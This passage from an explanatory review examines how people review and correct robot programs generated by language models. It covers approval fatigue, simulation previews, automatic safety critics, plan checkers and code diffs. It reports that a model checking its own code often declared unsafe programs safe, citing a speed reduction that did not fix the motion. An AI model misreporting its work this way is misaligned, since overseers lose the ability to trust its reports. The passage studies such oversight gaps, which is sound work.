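The overall figure may be lower than it would be in real work, partly because the testers used a special environment where they had none of their own files to lose. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it used the experiment to justify replacing most permission requests with an automatic classifier. The classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, but Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands it would have blocked in the same test. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier let through,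 so they would have added little as a second check. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

A robot operator who approves every step, at one request every two minutes, reaches the fiftieth request after an hour and 40 minutes. If attention fell with each request, as it seems to have done in this test, the operator would spend most of the working day at the lowest level of attention. Requests two minutes apart may be less tiring than a rapid series, or more distracting, but nobody has compared the two.

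A factory could make faults less rare by adding harmless test programs with known faults to the queue. It could also use these programs to measure its operators' detection rate.

### What a 97 per cent approval rate means

Anthropic also reports that users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* gives an earlier Anthropic figure of 93 per cent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

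A high approval rate alone doesn't prove this. Most requests are probably harmless, and a careful reviewer should approve those. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 requests are harmful. These three invented reviewers all approve 97 per cent:

| Reviewer | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches every harmful request | 30 of 30 | 0 of 970 | 970 |
| Catches about one in seven, like Anthropic's testers | 4 of 30 | 26 of 970 | 970 |
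| Refuses at random | 1 of 30 | 29 of 970 | 970 |

An approval rate alone doesn't show how well people review requests, because someone also has to know which requests were harmful. The same is true of robot code. If an operator approves 97 per cent of a model's programs, the programs may be very good, or the operator may be too tired to notice their faults.

Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents to them, so they don't approve everything by reflex. But they may reject a workable plan because they prefer a different approach, so the figure doesn't measure how often they detect faulty plans.

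The 97 per cent also excludes requests that users never see. According to Anthropic, 62 per cent of users have at some point bypassed all requests or turned them off for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests switched off.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents about seven kinds of action, such as reading sensitive files or running destructive commands. Sixty-four per cent said they often approved at least one kind without close review. The figure was 61 per cent among developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code. Reading code carefully and approving actions carefully seem to be separate habits, so a robot operator who reads code carefully may still approve actions without close review.

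Higher stakes did not appear to make developers more careful either. Sixty-five of them worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm, and they reported more unexamined approvals than the others for six of the seven kinds of action. The reason is unclear, because the survey relied on self-reports and some developers may be more honest about their habits or receive more requests.

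Review fails partly because the request can show the user too little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of incidents with agents and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases the user had allowed actions automatically, and in 31 the request gave too little information, with some cases in both groups. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains. A robot's request to run `put_first_on_second` has the same weakness, since it doesn't show the path that the arm will take, however carefully the operator reads it.

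### Would robot reviewers do better?

There are good reasons to hope that reviewers can find the faults in robot code. A company can train its reviewers and let them practise on one robot. Many robot programs are also shorter than the ones that Tufano and colleagues used, so reviewers have less code to check.

A small API may help even more, because an operator who works with the same 15 functions every day can learn which ones measure positions from the robot's base and which ones keep the motors running. No reviewer knows all of the thousands of functions that ordinary Python code can call.

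Kaufman and Murali had ten more programmers think aloud as they judged assertions. The programmers tended to do better if they could match each part of the requirement to a part of the code. Short instructions also suit this method. A reviewer who tried to match "put the red cube on the green one" to the faulty stacking program would find that nothing in it picks up the red cube.

Reviewers of ordinary software, however, can often rely on tests. One engineer whom Khojah and colleagues interviewed would take a quick look for anything absurd and otherwise rely on the test cases. A robot program written for a single request usually has no tests unless someone has already built a simulation of the task.

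The text may also lack the physical facts that a reviewer needs, as the apple program did. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested AI reviewers on ordinary software containing planted bugs that were wrong only by the conventions of a particular field. One function scheduled aircraft maintenance when a plane had reached its limits for both flying hours and flight cycles, although reaching either limit should have been enough. Detection rates ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, depending on the model and on how obscure the convention was. A person who doesn't know the convention would have no more information than the AI reviewers had. Training can teach a reviewer about the robot, but not about the current state of the room, such as where someone left a chair this morning.

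Time may be the hardest limit on human review. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69 per cent of developers agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the code that agents produce. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants took an average of 10.8 minutes when they fixed a hidden fault. At that rate, an operator with 40 new programs a day would spend more than seven hours on review. Many robot programs would take less time, especially if they needed no repairs. But Kaufman and Murali's participants needed about two minutes to catch a mistake in a single assertion, and even at two minutes per program, review would take 80 minutes a day.

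## Do simulation, automatic warnings and explanations help the reviewer?

Some designers show the reviewer the planned motion, and others have software check the motion or the plan and report problems, so that faults are easier to spot than in the code. Few have measured whether this improves reviewers' decisions.

### Judging a motion before it happens

The clearest measurement comes from a study of robot motion that involved no code. *Communicating and controlling robot arm motion intent through mixed-reality head-mounted displays* (Rosen, Whitney and colleagues, 2019) describes a preview for Baxter, a two-armed industrial robot. The user wears a HoloLens, a Microsoft mixed-reality headset that adds computer graphics to the wearer's view of the real room. The user places a virtual gripper where the robot's hand should go and says "plan". The headset then displays the arm's planned positions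 over the real table. The robot moves only if the user says "move". Otherwise the user can ask for another path or change the goal.

The researchers chose to draw the robot's motion as a sparse trail of arm positions, with a looping animation as an alternative. A line traced by the gripper would have been the easiest to read, but it would have left out the elbow, which can also hit things. Drawing every position of the arm would have cluttered the view.

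Rosen, Whitney and colleagues (2017) first reported the experiment in *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays*. They asked 32 novices to judge whether each of 14 arm movements would hit blocks on a table. The blocks hid one another, so nobody could see them all from one place. Each person did the task in three ways: watching the real arm with a stop button in hand, turning a 3D model on a monitor with a mouse, and wearing the headset.

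| Method | Correct judgements | Average time per movement | Workload out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real arm with stop button | 60% | Not comparable | 37 |
| Model on a monitor | 66% | 19.4 s | 42 |
| Headset | 76% | 12.0 s | 35 |

Participants judged significantly more accurately with the headset than with the monitor or by watching the real arm, and they were 38 per cent faster with the headset than with the monitor. (The 2017 paper gives the saving as 62 per cent, an error that the 2019 version corrects.) They were not significantly more accurate with the monitor than when watching the real arm (p = 0.065), which matters because most simulators show their results on a monitor. However, a reviewer using a monitor sees the motion before the real arm moves, so a correct judgement always comes in time.

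Practice may explain part of the improvement over the stop button, because everyone used the stop button first. The comparison between monitor and headset is fairer, because the researchers alternated which of the two came first.

Even with the headset, people misjudged about one movement in four. Suppose misses and false alarms were equally likely, so people caught 76 per cent of the collisions and rejected 24 per cent of the safe movements. If 20 per cent of proposed movements would cause a collision, 7.3 per cent of the movements people approved would still cause one. With the monitor, the figure would be 11.4 per cent.

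The headset also has practical drawbacks. The user has to line up the virtual robot with the real one by hand, and some participants said the two didn't always match. A mismatch of a few centimetres could make a path look clear when it isn't. The HoloLens draws the virtual arm in front of real objects that should hide it. In *Virtual, Augmented, and Mixed Reality for Human-Robot Interaction*, Walker, Phung and colleagues (2022) add that such headsets have a narrow field of view and that bright light washes out their images, which could be a problem in a factory. Researchers are still developing these previews, and *ROS2MR* (2026) connects one to motion planning in ROS 2.

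### Rehearsing a swarm's behaviour

A preview can also show what a program makes the robots do over a longer period. In *Auto-HSI*, an operator controls a robot swarm with hand gestures. During set-up, the operator demonstrates each gesture and describes in ordinary words how the robots should respond, and a language model writes the code. The prompt tells the model not to ask the operator for feedback on the code, so the operator has to judge it by how the swarm behaves in a simulator. The operator repeats or refines the request until satisfied, then starts to control the swarm, with no formal approval step.

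The researchers justify the simulator with a test of 270 generated programs. They designed 15 swarm behaviours by hand, such as moving forward or forming a shape, and described each one to three language models. The descriptions had three levels of detail and came either in one message or in several. Software then compared the robot positions set by the generated code with those in the handmade version.

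The behaviours matched in 91.4 per cent of trials. Basic movements and changes to existing behaviours always worked, but new shapes succeeded only 69 per cent of the time when the description was short or moderately detailed. Even the most detailed descriptions sometimes failed, so the researchers concluded that operators need to see the result and try again. The system's automatic check for valid code couldn't replace this step, because a program that forms the wrong shape may still compile.

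In one demonstration, an operator paused a simulated swarm and asked for two new gestures, one to stretch the formation vertically and the other horizontally. Both gestures did the same thing. The operator noticed this from the robots' movement and explained that the gestures should differ, and the model fixed the problem by changing one line of code.

A rehearsal is less informative if the simulated robots work too well. Three operators each controlled 50 simulated robots in three tasks, once with accurate wheels and once with random errors in wheel speed large enough to briefly turn a wheel backwards.

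| Task | Average time, accurate wheels | Average time, wheel errors |
|---|---|---|
| Push a ball into a goal | 194 s | 376 s |
| Pass through a maze | 188 s | 179 s |
| Push two balls into two goals | 162 s | 463 s |

All 18 attempts succeeded, but the ball tasks took two to three times as long with wheel errors. In one attempt, the ball slipped through a gap between the robots, and the operator had to turn the swarm around to retrieve it. An operator who had rehearsed only with accurate wheels would have known what to expect from the maze task but not from the others. These operators also watched the swarm from above, which the researchers say would rarely be possible in real use.

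### Five automatic critics

In the systems above, the person has to notice the problem. *RoboCritics* automates part of that work. The user describes a task in a chat window, and GPT-4o writes a program for a UR3e arm. A simulator runs the program and records the arm's joint angles, the position of each rigid section (link), the distances between links, and the time. Automatic critics then examine this execution trace, and each reports "OK", a warning or an error, with an explanation and a suggestion.

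| Critic | What it measures | Warning | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space use | The volume that the moving arm takes up | Over half of the permitted workspace | Beyond the workspace boundary |
| Collision | The gap between the gripper and each object | Below a set distance | The two overlap |
| Joint speed | The speed of a point on each link | Above 1 m/s | Above the robot's maximum |
| Gripper pose | Fast movement in the direction the fingers point, which could spear someone | Above a lower danger score | Above a higher danger score |
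| Pinch points | The gap between pairs of links | Below a set distance | Below a smaller distance |

The critic calculates speed by dividing the distance a point on the robot moves between two consecutive records by the time between them. If a point on the forearm moves 0.6 metres in 0.4 seconds, its speed is 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5 metres per second, so the critic issues a warning, or an error if the robot's maximum speed is lower than that. The critic repeats this for every link and every pair of consecutive records, so it can detect an elbow that moves fast while the hand moves slowly.

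The result is the average speed over the interval, so the critic can miss a short burst. If the point moved at 1.4 metres per second for 0.2 seconds and at 0.4 metres per second for the next 0.2 seconds, the average would be 0.9 metres per second and the critic would report no problem. More frequent records would reveal the burst.

The collision critic has a larger gap because it checks only the gripper, so it would miss an elbow hitting a shelf. It also treats objects as upright boxes, and a box around a rotated object includes some empty space at the corners. This could cause false alarms but wouldn't hide a real contact.

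The researchers tested the system with 18 people aged 19 to 68, split into two groups. Both groups had the chat, the code and the simulator, but only one group could use the critics and have the model revise a program after a warning. Everyone had ten minutes for each of three tasks: throwing objects away, sorting apples by ripeness and preparing breakfast. The researchers then scored each program with the same five critics, giving 2 points for no problem, 1 for a warning and 0 for an error.

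| Task | With critics | Without critics | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recycling | 6.78 | 5.56 | Yes (p = 0.026) |
| Sorting | 6.67 | 5.44 | Yes (p = 0.027) |
| Breakfast | 5.56 | 3.89 | No (p = 0.221) |

A gain of 1.2 points is slightly more than one critic's result improving by one step, such as from an error to a warning. Even with the critics, the average recycling program lost 3.2 points, roughly one error and one warning. The critics didn't significantly change how hard people found the work or how usable they found the system.

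The scoring favours the group with critics, because its members could consult the same checks that produced their scores. The score also ignores whether the robot completed the task, so a program that barely moved the arm could score well. The researchers did not compare the critics' findings with the judgement of robotics experts, so the critics' detection and false alarm rates are unknown.

The study shows that people act on warnings and that their programs then break fewer of the rules behind those warnings. The people may not have become better at finding faults themselves, because the critics found the faults and the model could make the repairs. Both groups had a simulator, so the results also suggest that people with only a simulator leave many measurable problems unfixed.

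The critics help only if people switch them on and take their warnings seriously. One participant focused on completing the task and treated the critics as a tool for fine-tuning at the end. Another wasn't bothered by joint speed and assumed that the robot would work behind protective barriers. That assumption might be reasonable in a fenced factory cell but would be dangerous on an open workbench.

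### When the model claims to have followed the rules

A simpler alternative to external critics is to put their rules in the prompt and have the model check its own program. RoboCritics compared the two approaches on the same three tasks. When checking its own program, the model could make up to five attempts, but it stopped early if it declared the program complete and made no more changes. In the other version, the external critics examined the trace after each attempt and sent their findings back to the model.

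| Task | Rules only in the prompt | External critics |
|---|---|---|
| Recycling | 5 points, 2 attempts | 8 points, 5 attempts |
| Sorting | 8 points, 3 attempts | 8 points, 5 attempts |
| Breakfast | 6 points, 2 attempts | 7 points, 5 attempts |
| Average | 6.3 points, 2.3 attempts | 7.7 points, 5 attempts |

When the rules were only in the prompt, the model often treated its programs as safe even though the trace showed collisions, high speeds or dangerous gripper movements. In one case, its explanation cited a call to `reduce_speed(25)` as a safety improvement, but the motion still broke the rules. A reviewer who checked that explanation against the code would have found the call, but only the trace could show whether the arm had slowed down enough.

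This was a small test. The two versions tied on one task, the version with external critics made twice as many attempts on average, and the critics again did the scoring. A model newer than GPT-4o might follow written rules more reliably, but a reviewer would still need the trace to confirm that it had.

The test is also relevant to a model's explanations of its own program, which differ from the handwritten explanations in Chen and colleagues' study of ball-carrying plans. A model's explanation deserves less weight than a critic's warning in a decision to approve, because only the warning is based on a measurement of the simulated motion.

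Neither version could reliably remove pinch points. The researchers attribute this partly to the limit of five attempts, the arm's starting position and the small robot API. Functions such as `move_to(x, y, z)` don't control the elbow, so the model may have no way to widen a dangerous gap between two links. A reviewer who still sees a pinch-point warning after several revisions should reject the program and ask the engineers for a better function or a different starting position.

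### Checking a plan against the user's rules

Software can also look for mistakes before there is any motion to simulate. In *VeriPlan*, Lee, Porfirio and colleagues (2025) use a model checker, a program that examines every state in a plan and reports any that break a rule. Their tasks were a dinner, a weekly schedule and a hospital visit, not robot work, but a robot's plan could go through the same steps:

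1. The user describes the task, and GPT-4 drafts a plan.
2. GPT-4 also extracts the user's rules, translates them into linear temporal logic (a notation for statements about order and time) and translates them back into English.
3. The user ticks the rules that are right, asks for new versions of the others and sets how strict each rule should be.
4. The model checker compares the plan with the rules and lists any that the plan breaks.
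5. GPT-4 revises the plan, for up to three attempts in all.

The user therefore reviews a short list of rules, and the software checks each step of the plan against them. Twelve people tried the full system and three reduced versions. They rated the full system's output significantly higher in quality than GPT-4's alone. They also rated it higher than a version in which they couldn't correct the rules. Five people gave up on that version after at most two attempts because it had got their rules wrong and they couldn't fix them.

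These ratings measure opinions. Lee and colleagues didn't count how many faulty plans people accepted with and without the checker, so the study can't show whether the system improved their decisions. Participants may have liked it because it caught mistakes or because it made them feel in control.

The checker is only as good as the translations. GPT-4 translates the rules in both directions and also translates the plan, so the checker could examine something slightly different from what the user read. One of the paper's own examples shows how hard this is to notice. The English rule is that the meatballs can't be cooked until their ingredients are mixed. The formula, with shorter names, is:

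```
G (not cook U mix)
```

Here `U` means "until" and `G` means "at every moment". The part in brackets means that no cooking happens until mixing does. With `G` in front, this has to be true at every moment, including when cooking starts. If `mix` is true only while someone is mixing, the formula rules out every plan that finishes the mixing before the cooking. The formula works if `mix` stays true afterwards, or if the `G` is removed. A user who saw only the English sentence would approve it whether or not the formula was right.

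That formula would make the checker reject a sensible plan, which the user would probably notice. A mistranslation that made a rule too weak would be more dangerous, because the checker would report an unsafe plan as valid.

VeriPlan picks the rules for each check partly at random, and it is less likely to pick those the user has marked as less strict. This may suit a preference for morning meetings, but a rule about keeping a robot away from people would have to be included in every check.

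Another system, *VerifyLLM* by Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov (2025), checks robots' household plans without involving a person. It also translates the task into temporal logic, but uses a language model instead of a model checker to look at each step together with its neighbours and decide whether to keep it, move it, delete it or add a step before it. In the paper's example, a plan for making tea includes pouring the tea twice but leaves out adding a tea bag to the cup. VerifyLLM deletes the second pouring and adds the missing step.

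Grigorev and colleagues tested plans for 71 household instructions by comparing them with reference plans. With Claude as the checker, the averages changed as follows:

| Errors per plan | Before the check | After the check |
|---|---|---|
| Steps out of order | 16.48 | 9.47 |
| Unnecessary steps | 9.14 | 8.32 |
| Missing steps | 10.28 | 10.17 |

The check found almost none of the missing steps. People in Virk and Liu's study also found omissions harder to notice, so an operator who approves a plan after a check like this may miss the same faults.

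The improvement in step order may look larger than it is, because the researchers compared the plans position by position. One extra step near the beginning shifts every later step and can make them all count as errors, so deleting it corrects them all at once. The original plans were also very poor, as they came from a language model with only one billion parameters. When the same model checked the plans, the number of missing steps rose slightly, to 11.18.

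In a separate test, VerifyLLM's best F1 score was 0.65 out of 1. This measure combines the share of real problems a checker finds with the share of its warnings that are correct. Grigorev and colleagues acknowledge that the system handles complicated timing and parallel tasks poorly, and that it needs a better way to match plans to what a particular robot can do. VerifyLLM's approval is therefore weak evidence that a plan is ready to run.

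### What a clean simulation leaves out

A simulation that produces no warnings shows only that the program worked in the scene as entered into the simulator. In RoboCritics, the language model, the simulator and the critics all use the same fixed file, which lists the position, size and orientation of every object. If the file puts a bottle in the wrong place, all three will use the wrong position, so neither the simulation nor the critics will reveal the error.

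Sangchai and colleagues' vision system had a typical position error of 5.4 centimetres. With an error that large, a real arm could knock over a bottle that the simulated arm passed at a distance of 4 centimetres. A collision warning that starts at 3 centimetres would not go off in the simulation. The reviewer could ask for more simulations in which each object is moved by the expected error, much as Auto-HSI added errors to the wheels.

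One successful simulation is also weak evidence that a program is reliable, because a program that works only some of the time, like those in the BEHAVIOR-Spatial tests, can still pass. A program that fails in 10 per cent of situations has a 90 per cent chance of passing one randomly chosen test and a 35 per cent chance of passing all ten if it is given ten. It would take 29 tests to bring the chance of passing them all below 5 per cent. The tests have to vary, because a fixed scene may produce the same result each time.

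Contact is difficult to simulate because small physical details can determine the outcome. RoboCritics uses simple, fixed grasping functions that don't account for an object's shape. Problems with the real gripper also kept participants from fully seeing how their programs performed on the physical arm.

Friction is one of these details. Suppose a gripper with two fingers lifts a half-kilogram bottle, and each finger presses with a force of 8 newtons. If the bottle is dry and the coefficient of friction is 0.5, each finger needs to press with about 5 newtons, so the grip holds. If the bottle is wet and the coefficient falls to 0.2, each finger needs about 12 newtons, so the bottle slips. The code is the same in both cases, and a simulation that assumes a dry bottle would show the grip holding in both.

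People are even harder to include in a simulation, because they may arrive after the review. At 1.5 metres per second, someone could walk 45 metres during a 30-second program, so a person who was in another room when the operator approved the program could be standing beside the arm before it finished. Unlike an ordinary simulation, a mixed-reality preview lets the operator see who is near the robot at that moment, but it can't show who will come in later. To protect that person, the robot needs sensors or limits that work while it is moving.

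## What happens when a person edits the program or asks for a correction?

A reviewer who finds a fault will often want to correct the program instead of rejecting it. The reviewer then needs to know how much of the corrected program still matches the version they checked, which depends mainly on how the correction was made.

### Four ways to correct a program

| Method | What the person must be able to do | What may change | What to check again |
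|---|---|---|---|
| Change the code by hand | Program, and understand the robot | The edited lines | Those lines and everything that depends on them |
| Move graphical blocks | Follow conditions and loops | The blocks that the person moves or replaces | Every affected branch, and the saved data behind any new block |
| Tell the model what is wrong | Notice the fault and describe it | Possibly the whole program | Every difference from the old version |
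| Press a button for an automatic fix | Judge the result | Possibly the whole program | Every difference, and whether the hazard has gone or only the warning |

Editing the code by hand is the most precise way to correct it but requires the most knowledge. According to *A Survey on End-User Robot Programming*, anyone who programs a robot with ROS needs to know at least a language such as Python or C++. They also need to understand reference frames, motion planning and kinematics, which relates the angles of an arm's joints to the position of its hand.

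A user can tell the model what is wrong without programming, as the drone user does in Vemprala and colleagues' paper. *User-on-the-Loop for Human-Robot Interaction* (Della Corte, 2026) applies the same idea to a small robot arm. The model writes Python-like pseudocode, and the user watches a simulation, asks for changes and then runs the result on the arm. In tests of three GPT models on nine tasks, GPT-5.2 succeeded without correction most often. Della Corte leaves a study with a larger group of non-technical users to future work.

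A fix button requires even less work from the user. In *RoboCritics*, for example, the user can have the model repair a program after a critic's warning without describing the fault or even understanding it. This makes it easy to accept the repair without reading the code.

### Moving blocks instead of rewriting code

Gargioni and Fogli (2024), in *Integrating ChatGPT with Blockly for End-User Development of Robot Tasks*, describe an environment for people who can't program. It controls COBOTTA, a small collaborative arm made by DENSO, and works as follows:

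1. The user describes a task in a chat with ChatGPT, such as picking up a highlighter, shaking it and putting it in a box, five times over.
2. ChatGPT returns a structured description of the task, not robot code.
3. Software converts the description into Blockly, Google's library of program blocks that fit together like puzzle pieces.
4. The user confirms the program or changes it by dragging and replacing blocks.
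5. A template that engineers wrote in advance turns the blocks into robot instructions.

The language model does nothing after the second step, so changing one block leaves the others unchanged. This is an advantage over asking the model for a new version.

But a block can stand for details that the user doesn't see. The block for an object refers to a photograph, a grip force and an approach height, which someone entered when they defined the object. A user who replaces "flask" with "test tube" changes all three. The block for a location refers to a saved position, so replacing it changes where the arm goes.

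The user should therefore simulate the program again after such a change. Gargioni's *Advancing End-User Development in Robotics with Large Language Models and Digital Twins* describes a 2025 version that lets the user do this with a virtual copy of the robot and its surroundings. Before each simulation, the user sets a condition, such as a sensor signal, to true or false. A program with one condition needs two simulations, because a mistake in the "otherwise" branch won't appear when the condition is true.

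Gargioni and Fogli had only planned a usability study. In *Human-Robot Collaboration in Healthcare*, Gargioni reports one with 12 people who had no background in computer science or robotics and had about six minutes for each of five tasks.

| Task | How participants created the program | Retries, all 12 people |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up, shake and place a flask | Chat | 5 |
| Choose a flask according to a sensor signal | Chat | 8 |
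| Repeat a movement | Chat, then a change to the number of repetitions in the blocks | 6 |
| Choose an action according to a person's signal | Blocks only | 22 |
| Choose a flask according to what the robot finds, twice | Chat, then an added loop in the blocks | 6 |

Eleven people completed every task, and the twelfth completed 70 per cent of the first task and all of the others. Nearly half of the retries came in the fourth task. Gargioni attributes these to conditions and multi-step reasoning, but the second and fifth tasks also had conditions. Building a program from blocks was probably harder than correcting one that the model had started, although participants had also had more practice by the fifth task.

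The study did not introduce errors deliberately, so it doesn't measure how many errors people would notice in the blocks. Two participants accepted the chat's suggestions without fully checking them, saying the system knew more than they did. Two others weren't sure whether a 2 in a repeat block meant two runs or three. They could have found out more easily from a simulation than from the block.

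Flowcharts are another graphical option. *Cocobo* (2024) converts robot programs into flowcharts that the user can edit, then converts the flowcharts back into code. It reports that even people with no coding experience could customise programs in its user study. However, *SkillComposer* (Woods and Seifi, 2026) notes that some users found the interface challenging without programming knowledge.

### Steps that the user did not ask for

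A system that fills gaps in a request can also add steps that the user didn't intend. *Understanding On-the-Fly End-User Robot Programming* tested how people react to this. The study's 21 participants used Tabula, a tablet program in which the user speaks a command and draws the robot's route on a map. Tabula then searches for the missing steps. For example, if the user says "put the groceries in the kitchen" and draws a route from the garage to the kitchen, Tabula adds a step to pick up the groceries and chooses a kitchen cabinet to put them in.

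Eleven people spoke well of these automatic assumptions, and 13 felt that they had lost some control over the program. Four people said both. Those in favour found the help natural and liked having fewer steps to specify. Eight of the critics doubted that the system knew enough to add objects and actions, and five wanted more control over exactly where the robot went.

Only one of the seven people unfamiliar with programming languages welcomed the assumptions. The group is small, but the result suggests that novices don't necessarily prefer a system that makes more decisions for them.

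Correcting a mistake was awkward because users couldn't edit a recorded command. They had to delete it and record it again, and four people said they would have preferred to edit it. The researchers propose labels that distinguish the user's own steps from those that Tabula added. Such labels would also help someone reviewing a corrected program to check the added steps first. No robot carried out these programs, so participants never saw the effects of a wrong assumption.

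### Changes to lines already approved

When a person asks a language model for a correction, the model usually rewrites all or part of the program. It may copy the approved lines exactly, but nothing guarantees this. The reviewer may also read the new version less carefully, although Chen and colleagues' experiment with revised ball-carrying plans was too small to settle that.

Parikka and Pieters (2025), in *LMPVC and Policy Bank*, print a good example. Their system lets a person control an industrial robot by voice, using a language model on a local computer. In response to "Draw a small circle", the model writes a program that works like this one:

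```python
for i in range(26):
    angle = 2 * math.pi * i / 25
    target = robot.get_pose()
    target.position.x += 0.05 * math.cos(angle)
    target.position.y += 0.05 * math.sin(angle)
    robot.add_waypoint(target)
robot.go()
```

The user then says "Double the radius", and the model changes 0.05 to 0.1 in both places. But the new version, as printed, lacks the last line, which starts the movement. This may be a printing mistake, since other listings in the paper contain typing errors. If the model did leave the line out, the arm would stay still, and the stored points might remain in the queue until a later command started the movement.

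Even an unchanged line can have a new effect. The program centres the circle on the arm's current position, which it gets from `get_pose`. After drawing the small circle, the arm stops on its edge, 5 centimetres from the centre. If nobody moves the arm back, the larger circle will be centred on that point and will reach 15 centimetres from the original centre, rather than the 10 a reviewer would expect from the new radius alone.

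The model can also misunderstand the correction. In a test of 50 commands, the system succeeded with 39. In two of the failures, the command included the phrase "back the other way", and the generated code moved the arm in the wrong direction.

### A slower arm on the same path

A correction can remove a warning without removing the danger. In this invented program, an arm moves a screwdriver across a bench in straight lines. A worker sits opposite the robot with both hands near the point x = 0.40, y = 0. Distances are in metres and speeds in metres per second.

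```python
set_speed(1.2)
move_to(0.40, -0.30, 0.10)   # screwdriver
close_gripper()
move_to(0.40, 0.30, 0.10)    # tray
open_gripper()
```

A critic warns that the arm moves faster than 1 metre per second. The user presses the fix button, and the new program differs in one line:

```diff
- set_speed(1.2)
+ set_speed(0.8)
```

The warning disappears, but the arm still carries the screwdriver straight through the place where the worker's hands are. No critic reported this, because the simulated scene didn't include the worker. The lower speed does help a little. The arm takes 0.75 seconds to cross the bench instead of 0.5, and it has 56 per cent less kinetic energy if it hits something. To avoid the hands, though, the program needs a different route, such as this one in place of the second `move_to`:

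```python
move_to(0.20, -0.30, 0.10)
move_to(0.20, 0.30, 0.10)
move_to(0.40, 0.30, 0.10)
```

The screwdriver now crosses the bench 20 centimetres closer to the robot. The reviewer would still have to decide whether that is far enough away, and check where the elbow goes.

Programmers often review changes with a line-by-line comparison like the one above, called a diff. This one shows that the fix changed only the speed. If the model had also lowered the tray position from 0.10 to 0.01, the diff would have marked that line too, whereas someone rereading the whole program might have missed the change. A diff also saves time. If a 40-line program goes through five corrections that change two lines each, the reviewer reads 10 changed lines instead of 200.

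However, the dangerous line in this example didn't change, so it doesn't appear in the diff. The reviewer would have had to notice it in the original program.

A changed line can also affect the lines after it. Suppose the tray were on a conveyor moving at 20 centimetres per second. The slower arm would arrive a quarter of a second later, when the tray had moved another 5 centimetres, and might drop the screwdriver beside it. A diff is less useful if the model renames variables or rearranges functions, because it marks most of the program as changed.

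The reviewer could also compare the execution traces of the two versions. In the screwdriver example, the arm's positions would be identical and only the times would differ, so the reviewer could easily see that the fix didn't change the path.

### Stored skills and the amount of new code

Another way to reduce rereading is to store a working program and have the model call it next time. In Parikka and Pieters' system, the user says "record policy", gives the robot a series of commands, then says "save policy" and supplies a name and a hint about when to use it. The system saves the generated code as text, which a programmer can edit later.

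One stored program, `full_check`, moves the arm above a partly assembled pump and calls two other stored programs, `parts_check` and `bolts_check`. When the user asks for a full inspection, the model only has to write a call to `full_check`. A reviewer who already knows the stored programs therefore has very little new code to check.

But if a programmer later edits `parts_check`, `full_check` will behave differently even though its own text hasn't changed, so someone has to check every stored program that calls the edited one. Stored programs can also contain steps that a new situation doesn't need. In the researchers' demonstration, the inspection included a search for a pipe that was already attached to the pump. The search did no harm, but an unnecessary movement might.

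Woods and Seifi's SkillComposer creates stored skills automatically. It controls a simulated robot that moves objects and feeds a person. One language model writes a program from five basic functions, a second judges whether it meets the request, and a static check looks for invalid calls. If the program passes, the robot runs it. Other software then turns sequences that recur in the accepted programs into new functions, called macros, such as `hand_object_to_user`. No person approves the program before it runs, and the interface doesn't list the skills it used until after the run.

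Twelve people with little or no programming or robotics experience tried both SkillComposer and a baseline without a second model or macros.

| Task | Successes, baseline | Successes, SkillComposer | Average requests, baseline | Average requests, SkillComposer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rearrange objects | 6 of 12 | 11 of 12 | 5.8 | 1.9 |
| Prepare a meal | 11 of 12 | 11 of 12 | 8.2 | 3.2 |
| Feed a person | 9 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 6.6 | 3.5 |

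Participants needed far fewer requests with SkillComposer than with the baseline, and 11 of the 12 preferred it. They finished the first two tasks two to three minutes faster. The feeding task took about half a minute longer, because it often needed small adjustments near the end and the baseline responded to these more quickly. Usability averaged 72.1 out of 100 for SkillComposer and 61.4 for the baseline, but the difference was not statistically significant.

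The macros probably weren't the main reason for the higher success rate in rearranging objects. In separate tests without participants, adding the second model greatly improved success on most kinds of task, while adding macros alone made little difference.

The macros shortened the programs. For feeding tasks with several steps, the average program fell from 10.4 function calls to 5.5, with success rates of 98 and 100 per cent, so a reviewer would have about half as many calls to read. For instructions about spatial relations, however, success fell from 76 to 40 per cent when the researchers added macros to the version with the second model. Results for these instructions varied widely, so some of that drop may be due to chance.

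The reviewer saves time only if they already know what each macro does. A language model writes each macro's name and description, and these may not match the macro's code. SkillComposer also relearns its macros after every accepted request, so a macro may change after someone has checked it. A fault in one macro would affect every program that calls it, so if `hand_object_to_user` brought a fork too close to a person's face, it would do so at every meal.

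SkillComposer converts macros back into basic functions before the robot moves, so a reviewer could read the expanded program instead of the shorter one with macros. If reviewers read the shorter program, the operator would have to freeze each macro once someone had approved it and treat any later version as new code.

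## Can review keep up when an agent rewrites its code during the task?

Some robot systems built in 2026 use a coding agent, a language model that can run software as well as write it. The agent writes a program, runs it, reads the result and revises the program, often many times. People who edit a program or ask for a correction eventually have a version to approve, but with these systems they may never have one.

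*A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) describes one version of this loop. The current program runs on simulated practice tasks, and software turns those runs into a written report. The agent then edits the program, using the report and a record of its earlier edits. It may change both the order in which the program uses its skills and the code inside each skill, so a reviewer who has already read the skills may have to read them again.

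In *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation* (Jia, Lin and colleagues, 2026), an agent revises its code during the task. It requests camera images from a real robot, writes short programs to calculate positions, sends movements and changes its code when it sees what happened. If a part doesn't fit, for example, it may take a closer look and write code for a different approach. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as the agent, the robot succeeded in 64 of 70 trials of tasks such as assembling parts, flipping dice and folding a towel. The agent made all the decisions during each trial, and people judged only afterwards whether it had succeeded.

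*Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that work through code, lists human oversight of safety-critical actions among the field's open problems. Two other robot systems offer more opportunity for human oversight because their code eventually stops changing.

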